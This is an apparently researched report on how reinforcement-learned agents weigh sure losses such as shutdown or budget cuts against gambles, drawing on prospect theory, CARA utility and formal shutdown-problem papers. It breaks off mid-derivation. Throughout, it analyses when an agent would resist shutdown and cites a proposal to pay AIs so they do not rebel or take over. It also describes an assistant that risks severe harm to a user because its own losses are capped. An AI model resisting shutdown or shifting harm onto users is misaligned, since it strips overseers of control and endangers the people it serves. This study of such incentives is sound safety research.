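# Risk attitudes of reinforcement-learned agents facing sure losses such as shutdown or budget cuts

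## What a sure loss and a risk attitude are for an agent trained on rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by scoring what it does and strengthening whatever led to high scores. Engineers use it to train game players and robot controllers, and the developers of AI assistants use it on large language models. Such an agent often has to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and how it ranks the two is its risk attitude. This report is about choices in which the certain outcome is a sure loss, such as a scheduled shutdown or a fixed cut to the agent's money, computing power or time.

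People facing a sure loss tend to gamble, although the same people usually play safe when they stand to gain. If trained agents had this disposition too, an agent facing shutdown might attempt a long shot at preventing it that it would otherwise avoid. This bears on what AI safety researchers call the shutdown problem, which is how to design agents that behave appropriately when somebody wants to switch them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usual informal and formal presentations of the problem need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of an existential risk. An agent that gambles may have a taste for risk when it is losing, or it may be doing what any reward-maximising agent would do in its place. Before interpreting its behaviour, we need to know what it would lose at shutdown and what more it would risk by resisting.

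### Reward, return and the end of both

Reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, and *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of notes on the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, writes it for a task that ends at step T as

G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T.

If the task has no end, this sum can grow without limit. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for each step of delay after the first. The return then satisfies G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}, with G_T = 0 if the task ends at step T. An agent that earns 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

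A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns each situation an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the average return over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The continuation value of a state is the expected return from that state onward.

Shutdown is modeled here as an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and in which it receives no further reward. An agent that is shut down loses its continuation value, which is 100 in the example above with γ = 0.99. Whether shutdown is a loss depends on the rewards. If the agent received −1 at each step instead of 1, its continuation value would be −100, and shutdown, with a value of 0, would be an improvement. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policies are better in a task of fixed length, but it can turn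 shutdown from a loss into a gain.

A loss is measured from a reference point. The theory of return has no such point because it only adds up rewards, but people do seem to judge outcomes against one. *Prospect Theory*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, illustrates this with Anthony, who has $1 million, and Betty, who has $4 million. Each can either own $2 million for certain or take an even chance of owning $1 million or $4 million. Their possible final positions are identical, so utility theory predicts that they will make the same choice if they value money in the same way. But the $2 million is a gain for Anthony and a loss for Betty, so human psychology predicts that he will take it and she will gamble. The textbook still uses utility theory as its basis for artificial agents, on the grounds that a theory that describes people well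 may not be a good basis for designing a machine.

For an agent facing a cut to its budget or running time, the natural reference point is the amount it had before. The mathematics of return does not require a trained policy to use that reference point. If an agent treats the same final position differently depending on where it started, all else equal, that is evidence that it acquired a reference point from training or its training data.

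### Risk attitudes, and risk in what

A risk-averse agent prefers a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average, a risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble, and a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. The strength of this attitude is measured by the certainty equivalent, which is the certain outcome that the agent ranks equal to the gamble. An experimenter can infer it from the agent's choices by offering the same gamble against a series of certain amounts and noting where the agent switches.

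An agent that perfectly maximises expected return is risk-neutral in return, because expected return is an average. Training pushes a policy towards that maximum but may leave it well short, so whether a particular trained policy ranks gambles by their expected return is an empirical question.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk-seeking" differently, for an agent that picks the action with the best prospects among its good outcomes and disregards how bad the bad ones are. The paper acknowledges that this differs from the usual notion, which depends on the curvature of a utility function. Its agents maximise a plain sum of rewards, so by the definition above they are risk-neutral in reward, however boldly they act.

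An agent's risk attitude also depends on whether it is measured over reward, resources or task results. Reward is the training signal, resources are what the agent uses up, such as money, compute and time, and task results are what its work produces. An agent that is risk-neutral about reward can have any risk attitude toward resources or task results. Suppose an agent has 100 hours of processor time and earns a reward of 1 for finishing a job and 0 otherwise. It must either give up 50 hours or accept a 50% chance of losing all 100. If the job needs 80 hours, the agent gambles, because it can't finish after the cut but has a 50% chance of finishing if it gambles. If the job needs 40 hours, the agent accepts the cut, because it can still finish with the remaining 50 hours. An observer who recorded only the hours would call the agent risk-seeking in the first case and risk-averse in the second,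 although it was risk-neutral about reward in both.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, relies on the same distinction. It gives the example of hedge-fund traders, most of whom are risk-averse with their own wealth but are paid in a way that makes them closer to risk-neutral with the fund's. It also warns against training aversion to risk in "points", a score that developers control. An AI might be cautious about points but also care about something else, in a way that leaves it nearly risk-neutral in money and compute.

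Measurements on language models should therefore keep the quantities separate. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing models trained to be cautious with money. In the Gemma models, where the effect was clearest, the caution carried over strongly to processor hours and more weakly to lives saved and to another user's money. Another reason to separate the quantities is that reward is usually given during training, and a trained agent facing a budget cut typically receives no reward signal. The cut changes its resources, and its response depends on how training shaped its attitude to them.

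### Prospect theory's formulas

The standard account of the human pattern is prospect theory, and its usual numerical form comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, who fitted it to the choices of 25 graduate students. It has two parts. A value function converts gains and losses x, counted from the reference point, into subjective value:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

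The exponent 0.88, the median of the students' fitted values, makes each further unit gained or lost count for slightly less than the one before. This favours risk aversion over gains and risk seeking over losses, because losing a second 50 hurts less than losing the first. This pattern is called the reflection effect.

The factor 2.25 measures loss aversion, the extra weight given to a loss over a gain of the same size. Loss aversion affects gambles that mix losses and gains. For example, the median student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of at least $202. The factor doesn't affect a choice among losses only, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. An agent can therefore show either loss aversion or a reflection effect without the other.

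In the second part of the theory, a weighting function takes the place of the probability p of a loss:

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

The formula for gains is the same, with 0.61 in place of 0.69. The function inflates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones, so a 50% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.45 and a 5% chance gets about 0.11. For rare losses, this inflation outweighs the curvature of the value function, and people become risk averse rather than risk seeking. The median student judged a 5% chance of losing $100 equal to a certain loss of $8, although the expected loss is $5. An experiment that offers an agent a small chance of disaster is therefore a poor test for the reflection effect, even if the agent has learned the effect perfectly from human text.

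### A sure loss of 50 against a half-chance of losing 100

The average of the gamble is a loss of 50, the same as the sure loss. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent.

For the agent that follows prospect theory, the sure loss has a value of −2.25 × 50^0.88, or about −70. Losing 100 has a value of about −129, which becomes about −59 when multiplied by the weight of 0.454, so the agent takes the gamble. Its certainty equivalent is a loss of about 41, so it would accept a sure loss only if it were smaller than that. Tversky and Kahneman directly measured a median loss of 42. The curvature of the value function and the distortion of probability both favor the gamble here. With the curvature alone, the certainty equivalent would be a loss of about 45.

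A third kind of agent has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), meaning an aversion to risk that does not change with wealth. Its utility function is u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw), where a larger a means more caution. Dhoot and colleagues train their models towards a = 0.01 per dollar, a value that Forethought uses as a running example while leaving open a broad range of others. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is

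CE(X) = −(1/a) ln E[exp(−aX)],

where E stands for the average. For a half-chance of losing 100, the average inside the logarithm is 0.5 × e + 0.5 = 1.859, and the certainty equivalent comes to −62. This agent takes the sure loss of 50 and would accept one of up to about 62 to be rid of the gamble.

The second and third agents are about equally risk-averse when choosing among gains. For a 50% chance of winning 100, prospect theory's formulas give a certainty equivalent of about 37 (the measured median was 36), and the CARA agent's is 38. A test therefore has to include choices among losses to tell the two agents apart.

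The two also respond differently to the size of the stakes. Under prospect theory's power function, the equivalent sure loss grows in proportion to the amount at risk, and a half-chance of losing 10,000 is as bad as a sure loss of about 4,100. The CARA agent with a = 0.01 would accept a sure loss of about 9,930 to avoid the same gamble, but is practically risk-neutral about a half-chance of losing 1. An experimenter who tests only small sums therefore learns little about an agent's attitude to large ones.

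### When gambling reveals a risk attitude

In the example with the sure loss of 50, the gamble can end worse than the sure loss, which is not true of many real cases. Suppose an agent is due for shutdown, which is worth 0 to it, and it can try to prevent the shutdown. With probability p it succeeds and collects a continuation value V, greater than 0. Otherwise the operators shut it down anyway, which is again worth 0.

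Accepting shutdown is then a dominated option, meaning it is never better than resisting and sometimes worse. For any increasing utility function u, p·u(V) + (1 − p)·u(0) is greater than u(0) whenever p is above zero. The CARA agent therefore resists however large its a is, even if the chance of success is one in a million. Such resistance shows that the agent ranks continued operation above shutdown, but it gives no information about the agent's attitude to risk. Compliance in the same set-up is not evidence of caution either, because the agent may see no value in continuing, may not have noticed the opportunity to resist, or may follow a trained rule about obeying its operators.

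An agent's risk attitude can affect its choice only if the bad outcome is worse than the sure loss. Suppose a failed attempt to resist brings a penalty as well as shutdown, and is worth −25, while success is worth 100. The risk-neutral agent now resists if 100p exceeds 25(1 − p), which happens when its chance of success is above 20%. The formulas above give different thresholds for the other agents.

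| Agent | Certainty equivalent of a half-chance of losing 100 | Resists if failure is worth 0 | Resists if failure is worth −25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | −50 | at any chance of success | above 20% |
| CARA, a = 0.01 | −62 | at any chance of success | above 31% |
| Prospect theory, reference point at continued operation | −41 | at any chance of success | above about 7% |
| Prospect theory, reference point at shutdown | −41 | at any chance of success | above about 37% |

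The two prospect-theory agents have identical parameters but different reference points. One measures outcomes against the continued operation it had expected, so every outcome short of success is a loss and the gamble looks attractive. The other has already adjusted to shutdown, so it sees success as a gain and failure as a loss, and loss aversion discourages it from gambling. An experiment that doesn't specify the reference point can therefore find either behavior in agents with the same underlying attitude.

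Whether an agent resists also depends on the odds. At a 50% chance of success, all four agents resist, because the average outcome is good enough that even the cautious ones accept the risk. At 15%, only the first of the prospect-theory agents resists. Resistance is therefore evidence of risk seeking only if the gamble's average outcome is no better than the sure loss and its bad outcome is worse, both measured in the quantity the agent maximises. The agent must also know the odds, because an agent that overestimates its chances can appear risk-seeking when it isn't.

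Operators can also keep acceptance from being a dominated option by rewarding it. Forethought proposes paying AI systems to cooperate, because an AI that expects modification or shutdown whatever it does has little to lose by rebelling. The payment needed depends on the AI's risk attitude. A risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over everything would demand more than half of everything. Forethought calculates that a CARA agent with a = 0.01 would settle for about $394, even if it thought it had only a 51% chance of receiving the money.

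A sure loss can also be dominated when the gamble looks ordinary. Jarne Ornia and colleagues study agents with limited liability, which cannot lose more than the budget they hold. If the agent in the example from the last part holds only 50, a loss of 100 takes 50 from the agent, and its owner bears the other 50. The sure loss of 50 and the worst result of the gamble now both leave the agent with an empty budget, so the sure loss is dominated. The CARA agent that would have paid 62 to avoid the gamble therefore takes the gamble. The description of the gamble has not changed, so a reader of such an experiment needs to know how much the agent held when it chose.

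### Shutdown and budget cuts

Shutdown ends all further reward, whereas a budget cut leaves the agent running with fewer resources and can vary in size. If an agent has 200 processor hours and must choose between a sure cut of 50 and a 50% chance of losing 100, it survives every outcome, and the worst outcome is worse than the sure loss. The experimenter can vary the sure cut until the agent's choice switches, which gives the gamble's certainty equivalent in hours. Before drawing conclusions about reward, the experimenter must still check how reward depends on hours, as with the job that needed 80 hours.

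Shutdown at a given time is a loss of fixed size. Once the agent is off, it can lose no more reward, unless the designers penalize how it got there. By default, then, a failed attempt to avoid shutdown is worth the same as compliance, so compliance is normally dominated by the attempt. Tests can still measure risk attitude to some extent by varying the time of shutdown, since a later shutdown is a smaller loss. An agent that earns 1 a step at γ = 0.99 has a continuation value of about 39 if it expects to run for another 50 steps, and 100 if it expects to run forever. Tests can offer it a choice between a certain 50 steps and a gamble between more and fewer.

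A budget cut that leaves an agent with nothing to spend is in effect a shutdown, because the agent can no longer act. Being close to that state can affect the agent's choices well before it gets there. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) analyses an agent with linear rewards and no reference point. Near an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave once it enters, Chen finds that the agent avoids risk when its prospects are good and takes risks when every option is a losing one.

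## Mathematical models: when a risk-neutral agent gambles to avoid ruin

### An absorbing boundary

In the model that Chen analyses, the agent's position is a whole number S, which could stand for money, energy or any other stock that keeps it going, and ruin lies at 0. At each step the agent chooses between a safe action, which changes S by a fixed amount Δs, and a risky action, which raises S by Δw with probability p and otherwise changes it by Δℓ, a negative number. The reward is the change in S. The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a position equal to the reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the position that follows:

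V(S) = max{Δs + γV(S + Δs), p[Δw + γV(S + Δw)] + (1 − p)[Δℓ + γV(S + Δℓ)]}.

The expression before the comma is the value of the safe action, and the one after it is the value of the risky action. Once S reaches 0 or less, the process stops and the position has a fixed value C, which is zero or negative.

Chen compares growth environments, where both actions raise S on average, with decline environments, where both lower it. In each, the risky action has the larger average effect. In the growth example, the safe action adds 1, while the risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95 and ruin is worth −100. An agent that compared only next-step averages would always gamble. The optimal agent plays safe in the 30 positions nearest ruin, where a single loss would end the process, and gambles everywhere above them.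 If it lost a gamble in those 30 positions, it would lose its future gains as well as 30 points, and far from ruin those gains are worth 5.1/(1 − 0.95) = 102.

In the decline example, the safe action subtracts 16. The risky action adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, for an average loss of 18. The discount factor is again 0.95, and ruin is worth −100,000. The safe action now loses less per step on average, but the optimal agent still gambles in the 16 positions nearest ruin. The safe action leads straight to ruin from any of these positions, while the gamble has a 40% chance of moving the agent 30 places further away. Chen calls this the hail Mary effect. Winning the gamble only delays ruin, because both actions lose ground on average and the agent eventually reaches ruin under any policy.

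Chen solved the equation numerically for 495 combinations of parameters. In all 69 decline combinations, the optimal agent gambled when it was nearest ruin. Both the cautious zone and the gambling zone remained when outcomes included random noise with a spread of up to half the size of a loss. An agent that learned by trial and error (Q-learning) behaved the same way.

Someone who recorded only S would see a reflection effect here, although the agent picks the option with the highest expected return every time.

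### A figure for loss aversion without loss aversion

Chen also derives a number that resembles the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 in prospect theory. It is the value the agent would lose by moving down one loss, divided by the value it would gain by moving up one win:

λ(S) = |V(S) − V(S + Δℓ)| / |V(S + Δw) − V(S)|.

In growth environments this ratio settles to a constant as S increases. Far from ruin the agent always gambles, and V(S) approaches its ceiling, which is 102 in the example. Let u(S) be the shortfall from that ceiling. The Bellman equation then reduces to u(S) = γ[p·u(S + Δw) + (1 − p)·u(S + Δℓ)], and far from ruin its solution shrinks geometrically with distance. A win multiplies the shortfall by some number z between 0 and 1. A loss multiplies it by z^(−r), where r is the size of the loss divided by the size of the win. Substituting these into the reduced equation gives a condition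 that fixes z, and the ratio follows:

γ[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1, and λ = (z^(−r) − 1)/(1 − z).

For p = 0.65, γ = 0.95 and r = 30/24 = 1.25, the solution is z ≈ 0.600. A win therefore shrinks the shortfall from 1 to 0.6, a decrease of 0.4. A loss raises it to about 1.89, an increase of 0.89. The increase after a loss is about 2.23 times the decrease after a win. Chen checked the formula against 343 numerical solutions and found a median error of 0.14%.

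The ratio depends on the parameters, so its closeness to 2.25 is a coincidence. With wins and losses of equal size and the same discount factor, the ratio is 1.55 at p = 0.55, 2.14 at p = 0.65 and 4.34 at p = 0.80. These cases show that the boundary alone can produce the asymmetry. In each of 48 combinations of p, γ and r, the boundary contributed more to the ratio's excess over 1 than the larger size of the losses did.

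Chen warns that λ compares slopes of a value function and does not estimate the psychological parameter. The agent's choices support this. A person with a loss-aversion factor of 2.23 who judged each gamble separately would refuse the growth example's risky action, because a 35% chance of losing 30 would outweigh a 65% chance of gaining 24. Chen's agent has the same ratio far from ruin but takes this gamble at every step, because the gamble's expected return already includes the greater effect of losses and is still higher than the safe action's.

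### How bad ruin has to be

The result in the decline example depends heavily on the value of −100,000 assigned to ruin. At a discount factor of 0.95, postponing this penalty by one step is worth about 5,000 points, while the gamble's average is only 2 points worse than the safe action's. A two-move version, short enough to solve by hand, shows how the choice changes with the penalty.

Suppose the agent is at position 10 with two moves left, and surviving both moves brings no further reward or penalty. The safe action costs 16 and leads to ruin, so its value is −16 + 0.95C. The gamble costs 18 on average and leads to ruin with probability 0.6. With probability 0.4 it takes the agent to position 40, from which the safe action costs another 16 and leaves the agent alive at 24. The value of the gamble is therefore

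−18 + 0.95 × (0.6C + 0.4 × (−16)) = −24.08 + 0.57C.

The gamble is better only if C is below about −21. If ruin is worth 0, the agent accepts it.

Without a time limit, the penalty for ruin has to be far larger to justify gambling, because an agent that survives keeps losing. Losing 16 a step forever has a value of −16/(1 − 0.95) = −320. If the value of ruin, C, is higher than that, ruin is better than continuing to lose, and the agent has no reason to delay it. C has to be somewhat below −320 to make up for the gamble's worse average, and from position 10 gambling is the better choice only if C is below about −357.

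| Value of ruin (C) | Safe action, two moves left | Gamble, two moves left | Better choice, two moves left | Better choice, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16 | −24 | safe action | safe action |
| −100 | −111 | −81 | gamble | safe action |
| −1,000 | −966 | −594 | gamble | gamble |
| −100,000 | −95,016 | −57,024 | gamble | gamble |

So the boundary and the downward drift alone are not enough to produce the hail Mary effect. Chen varied the value of ruin in 12 combinations and found no effect on the plateau of λ, as expected for a quantity measured far from ruin, but reports no such test for decline. The caution in the growth example also depends on the penalty. At position 7, a win would put the agent just beyond the 30 dangerous positions. If ruin were worth 0 instead of −100, gambling there would be better than walking the remaining 24 steps.

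The decline example can apply to shutdown even though shutdown usually carries no penalty of this kind. Chen's rewards are changes in the stock, but an agent's reward need not be. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step it stays running, while its budget moves exactly as in the decline example. Ruin then deprives it of future rewards even if C is 0. At position 10, the safe action brings one more reward and then ruin, whereas the gamble brings the same reward and a 40% chance of more. The safe action is therefore dominated, and any agent that prefers more reward to less would gamble.

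### Limited liability

Chen's agent bears its losses in full. At position 10 it can still suffer a loss of 50 and the penalty for ruin on top. Jarne Ornia and colleagues study the opposite case, in which ruin caps what the agent can lose. They build on the survival bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks among actions with random payoffs and must stop when its budget runs out. Each reward R is added to the budget b, but the budget cannot fall below zero, so the agent experiences a clipped reward:

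R̃ = max(−b, R) if b > 0, and R̃ = 0 if b = 0.

The agent maximises the sum of clipped rewards over a fixed number of steps. Its expected return from step t splits into two terms:

v_t(b) = E[R̃] + Σ P(b′ | b) v_{t+1}(b′),

where the sum runs over the positive budgets b′ that the agent might have next. The first term reflects limited liability. It encourages gambling at low budgets, because the agent feels only part of a large loss. The second term reflects survival. It encourages caution, because an agent that runs out of budget gets nothing from later steps.

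The paper's running example is an AI assistant whose budget is the goodwill of the person it is helping. The person ends the conversation when the goodwill runs out. A satisfied person is worth 10 to the assistant, a neutral person 1, a dissatisfied person −20 and a very dissatisfied person −100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme answer, which goes into great depth.

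| Action | Possible results | Average reward | Average with a budget of 10 and one step left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10, the assistant can lose at most 10, so losses of 20 and 100 both become losses of 10. The moderate answer's average rises from 7 to 9 − 1 = 8, and the extreme answer's rises from 4.5 to 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, so the assistant gives the extreme answer. That answer is also less risky for the assistant, because both answers now lead to either 10 or −10, and the extreme answer leads to −10 half as often. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion would therefore prefer it too. The person receiving the answer still faces a 5% chance of the full −100, of which the assistant bears only a tenth.

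The extreme answer has the higher expected reward at any budget below 50, and at 50 the two answers tie at 7. A larger budget lowers the assistant's expected reward at the last step, from 9 at a budget of 10 to 8.5 at 20 and 7 at 50, because the assistant has more to lose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove in general that the optimal return at the last step never rises with the budget.

Their other results describe how the balance shifts with the budget and the number of steps left. Above a certain budget, the agent simply picks the action with the highest average reward, and the budget needed for this falls as the end approaches. At low budgets with many steps to go, it picks the action most likely to keep it running. The theorem for survival of the next step requires the safest action to have a large enough advantage in survival probability over every alternative. If ε is the most immediate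 reward the agent could give up by playing safe, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest continuation values across budgets, an advantage of

(ε + v_max − v_min)/v_max

is enough. The paper argues informally that this quantity shrinks as the horizon grows, since continuation values rise with the number of steps left while the gap between them need not rise as fast.

When the budget is low and few steps remain, the agent instead picks the action with the best upside, meaning the average contribution of its good outcomes alone. The theorem's condition is sufficient but far from necessary. With one step left, it guarantees that the assistant prefers the extreme answer to the moderate one only for budgets up to 0.5, although the assistant has this preference at every budget below 50.

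Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed optimal policies for the assistant, for a randomly generated problem with ten actions and for a game with two coins. In the coin game, a silver coin pays $1 for certain, while a golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Without limited liability, the silver coin would always be the better choice, since the golden coin's average payoff is 0. If the agent has $1 and three rounds to play, working backwards from the last round gives an expected final wealth of $6.875 if it starts with the golden coin and $6.50 if it starts with the silver one, so it gambles first. With ten rounds it starts with the silver coin, because choosing silver throughout leaves it with $11, and a golden coin at the start would put all ten rounds at risk. The other two problems show the same pattern. With a low budget, the agent collects more reward over short horizons than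 the best average action would bring if losses were not capped, and less over long horizons because it has to play safe.

Increasing the penalty for the bad outcome has no effect. If designers changed the −100 to −1,000, an assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that designers can instead add reward to the outcomes of a safer action, provided that this action shares no outcomes with the one they want to prevent. In the example, designers would raise the reward for leaving the person neutral, an outcome that only asking for detail produces. With a budget of 10 and one step left, a bonus of more than 8 is enough. Rewarding satisfaction would not work, since the extreme answer is the most likely to produce it. If every available action shares outcomes with the harmful one, the paper's results do not guarantee that rewards can prevent the harm.

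They also propose having the agent plan over more steps, so that it has more to lose by running out of budget. They estimate that the number of extra steps needed is roughly proportional to the agent's current expected return divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability. In their computed policies, the agent dropped the risky action once the planning horizon reached somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. This remedy suits a budget that the agent can protect by acting carefully. When the threat is a shutdown ordered by somebody else, a longer horizon also increases the agent's incentive to resist, because the agent would lose more continuation value.

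Chen's declining agent and this assistant both gamble close to ruin, but they would react differently to a penalty for ruin. Suppose designers penalized the assistant by an amount K, on top of its budget, whenever the conversation ended early. The extreme answer would then be worth 9 − 0.05K, and above K = 160 the assistant would ask for more detail instead. A heavier penalty deters gambling here because the cautious action avoids ruin. In Chen's decline example the cautious action also leads to ruin, so a heavier penalty makes the gamble more attractive. Anyone who wants to discourage an agent from gambling therefore needs to know whether its cautious action avoids ruin.

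### Passing or failing

The agents described so far add up rewards that can take many values. In other tasks, the agent's only reward depends on whether it reaches a target. Suppose an agent needs 10 points to pass, has 6 and has one move left. It can take 2 points for certain or a 30% chance of 5 points. The gamble averages only 1.5 points, but the certain 2 points would leave the agent with 8, and it would fail. The gamble would bring it to 11 points 30% of the time, so an agent that maximises its chance of passing will take the gamble.

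Risk attitude has no effect on this choice. Call the return 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let P be the probability of passing. For any utility function u, the expected utility is

P·u(1) + (1 − P)·u(0) = u(0) + P·[u(1) − u(0)].

As long as the agent prefers passing to failing, the bracket is positive and expected utility rises with P. The shape of u doesn't matter, because only two of its values enter the formula. Distorting the probabilities doesn't change the ranking of options either, as long as higher probabilities always get higher weights. Cautious, reckless and risk-neutral agents therefore all choose whatever makes passing most likely. They value points only as a means of passing, just as the agent with a job to finish values processor hours only as a means of finishing it.

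The target acts like a reference point. An agent with 9 points would take the certain 2 points, which are enough to reach the target. It would turn down a 90% chance of 20 points, even though that gamble averages 18. Biologists and economists have applied similar reasoning to hungry animals and failing banks.

The agent's choice also depends on how many moves it has left. If the agent with 6 points had two moves, each offering the same choice, it would play safe, because taking 2 points twice guarantees a pass. If somebody removes one of those moves, the same agent gambles, because it can no longer pass by playing safe. An observer could easily but wrongly conclude that the cut had made the agent reckless, or that the agent was reacting to the loss as a person might.

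In such a task, an experimenter can learn about risk attitude only from choices that leave the chance of passing unchanged. The agent with 6 points and one move left could choose between 1 point for certain and an even chance of 2 points, and it would fail either way. If only passing matters, it should be indifferent, so a consistent preference would reveal an attitude to points beyond their effect on passing. Alternatively, the experimenter could score the task with at least three different returns, so that the shape of the utility function can affect how the agent ranks its options.

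### Whether shutdown is a loss at all

The threshold of −320 in the decline example exists because an agent with negative rewards can gain by stopping. Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove this for highly idealised agents in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They define death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. In their formalism, the probabilities of the next observation can sum to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of dying at that step. They show that an agent maximising expected reward treats death exactly like an absorbing state with a reward of 0, even if nobody has written that 0 into the model.

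Whether the agent avoids death depends on the sign of its other rewards. An agent that knows its environment and whose rewards are never negative avoids any action that leads to certain death, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all its rewards are negative, it takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best, because the implicit reward for death stays at 0 while the others shift. If the designers model death as an explicit state and shift its reward along with the rest, the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

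Suppose an agent earns 0.5 a step, with γ = 0.99, and has a 10% chance of preventing its shutdown if it tries. Its continuation value is 50, so an attempt is worth 5 and compliance is worth 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the continuation value becomes −50 and an attempt is worth −5. Compliance is still worth 0, so the agent complies. The designers have changed only the reward scale, not the agent's chances or its risk attitude. Martin and colleagues suggest that such a scale might serve as a safety device, because an agent would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, but they acknowledge that this agent would also be a hazard. They also warn that the agents they model are incomputable and that real ones may behave differently.

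They also show that AIXI, an idealised agent that learns about its environment by weighing every computable possibility, becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk. It can never observe its own death, so nothing in its experience can correct this confidence. In the long run, its estimate of the probability of dying on the path it is following goes to zero, whatever the true probability. Such an agent could take more and more dangerous gambles without being risk-seeking, because it had survived the earlier ones.

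The sign of the rewards that designers write down may not determine how a trained agent behaves, because the agent may learn to pursue something else. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider the goals an agent could have learned, which they represent as every reward function under which its behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent that always found the coin at the end of the level could have learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. Their argument concerns an agent that can choose to shut down in a new situation, from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training.

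An agent collects the reward of the shutdown state only once, but if it continues, it may be able to visit some other state repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.9, occupying a state at every step is worth 10 times its reward. If a learned goal gives shutdown a reward of 5 and the repeatable state a reward of 0.3, shutting down is worth 5 and continuing is worth 3, leaving aside the one-step discount that applies to both. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 0.3 and continuing is worth 50. The swapped goal fits the training data equally well, because the agent never visited either state in training. If there are n suitable repeatable states, each goal under which shutting down is best has n such counterparts under which continuing is best, so continuing is best under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. With nine such states, the share is at least 90%.

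Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to pick any of the compatible goals. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that the discount factor is high enough and that no rewards are negative. The last assumption matters for the reason Martin and colleagues identified. If shutdown has a reward of −1 and the repeatable state a reward of −0.5, shutting down is worth −1 and continuing is worth −5. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth −0.5 and continuing worth −10, so the agent still prefers to shut down and the argument fails.

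Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much the theorem shows. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* rejects the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely, because that would mean that what an agent learns in training has no bearing on states it has not visited. In the paper's example, an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an unattended albino snake, even if it has never come across one, because trained models learn general features such as what theft is. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour requests may honour a request to shut down in an unfamiliar situation. The paper grants that current training may include too few shutdown requests, but argues that the theorem provides no significant new evidence that shutdown will be hard to secure when a catastrophe is at stake.

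*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives the theorem more weight. It groups the result with theorems about optimal policies and experiments in small simulated worlds, and concludes that researchers have proven or measured power-seeking wherever proof and measurement are currently possible. It adds that the result is analytic rather than experimental, and that whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a loss is still an open empirical question. It also notes that Alexander Turner, lead author of the optimal-policy theorems, has argued that trained policies do not generally optimise reward.

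The objection to equal chances is strong for language models, because their training text is full of instructions, requests and machines being switched off. We have less reason to favour one compatible goal over another for a small agent that has never encountered anything like an off switch, but equal chances are still an assumption. Krakovna and Kramar list it among the assumptions they would like to see relaxed.

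A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley says that, under certain conditions, an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button will try to prevent the press if it prefers what would happen without it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that a shutdown request carries information that can change this preference. Suppose an agent values continuing at 100, and a request convinces it that continuing has a 10% chance of leading to a disaster worth −1,000. Continuing is now worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, and shutdown is the better outcome. This works only if the agent counts the disaster as bad and believes that the person making the request knows something it does not.

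Neither theorem is about risk attitude. In Krakovna and Kramar's setting, the agent can avoid shutdown with certainty, so its choice involves no gamble. Thornley's agent can only change the probability that the shutdown button is pressed, but a cautious agent has as much reason as a reckless one to raise the chance of the outcome it prefers.

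## Experiments with small trained agents: what learning itself adds

The agents in the mathematical models know the odds and calculate the best policy. A trained agent must learn from experience what each option is worth, and the way it learns can give it a risk attitude that does not come from its reward. Small agents are useful for studying this because an experimenter who wrote the reward can calculate the best choice and compare it with what the agent does.

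### When bad surprises count double

A simple learner keeps an estimate V of what an option pays. After each payoff x, it moves the estimate part of the way towards x:

V ← V + α(x − V).

The difference x − V is the prediction error and α is the learning rate. If α is small, the estimate settles near the average payoff and the learner is risk-neutral.

Suppose the learner instead applies a rate α⁺ to positive errors and α⁻ to negative ones, and the option pays H with probability p and a smaller amount L otherwise. The estimate settles where the upward and downward moves balance:

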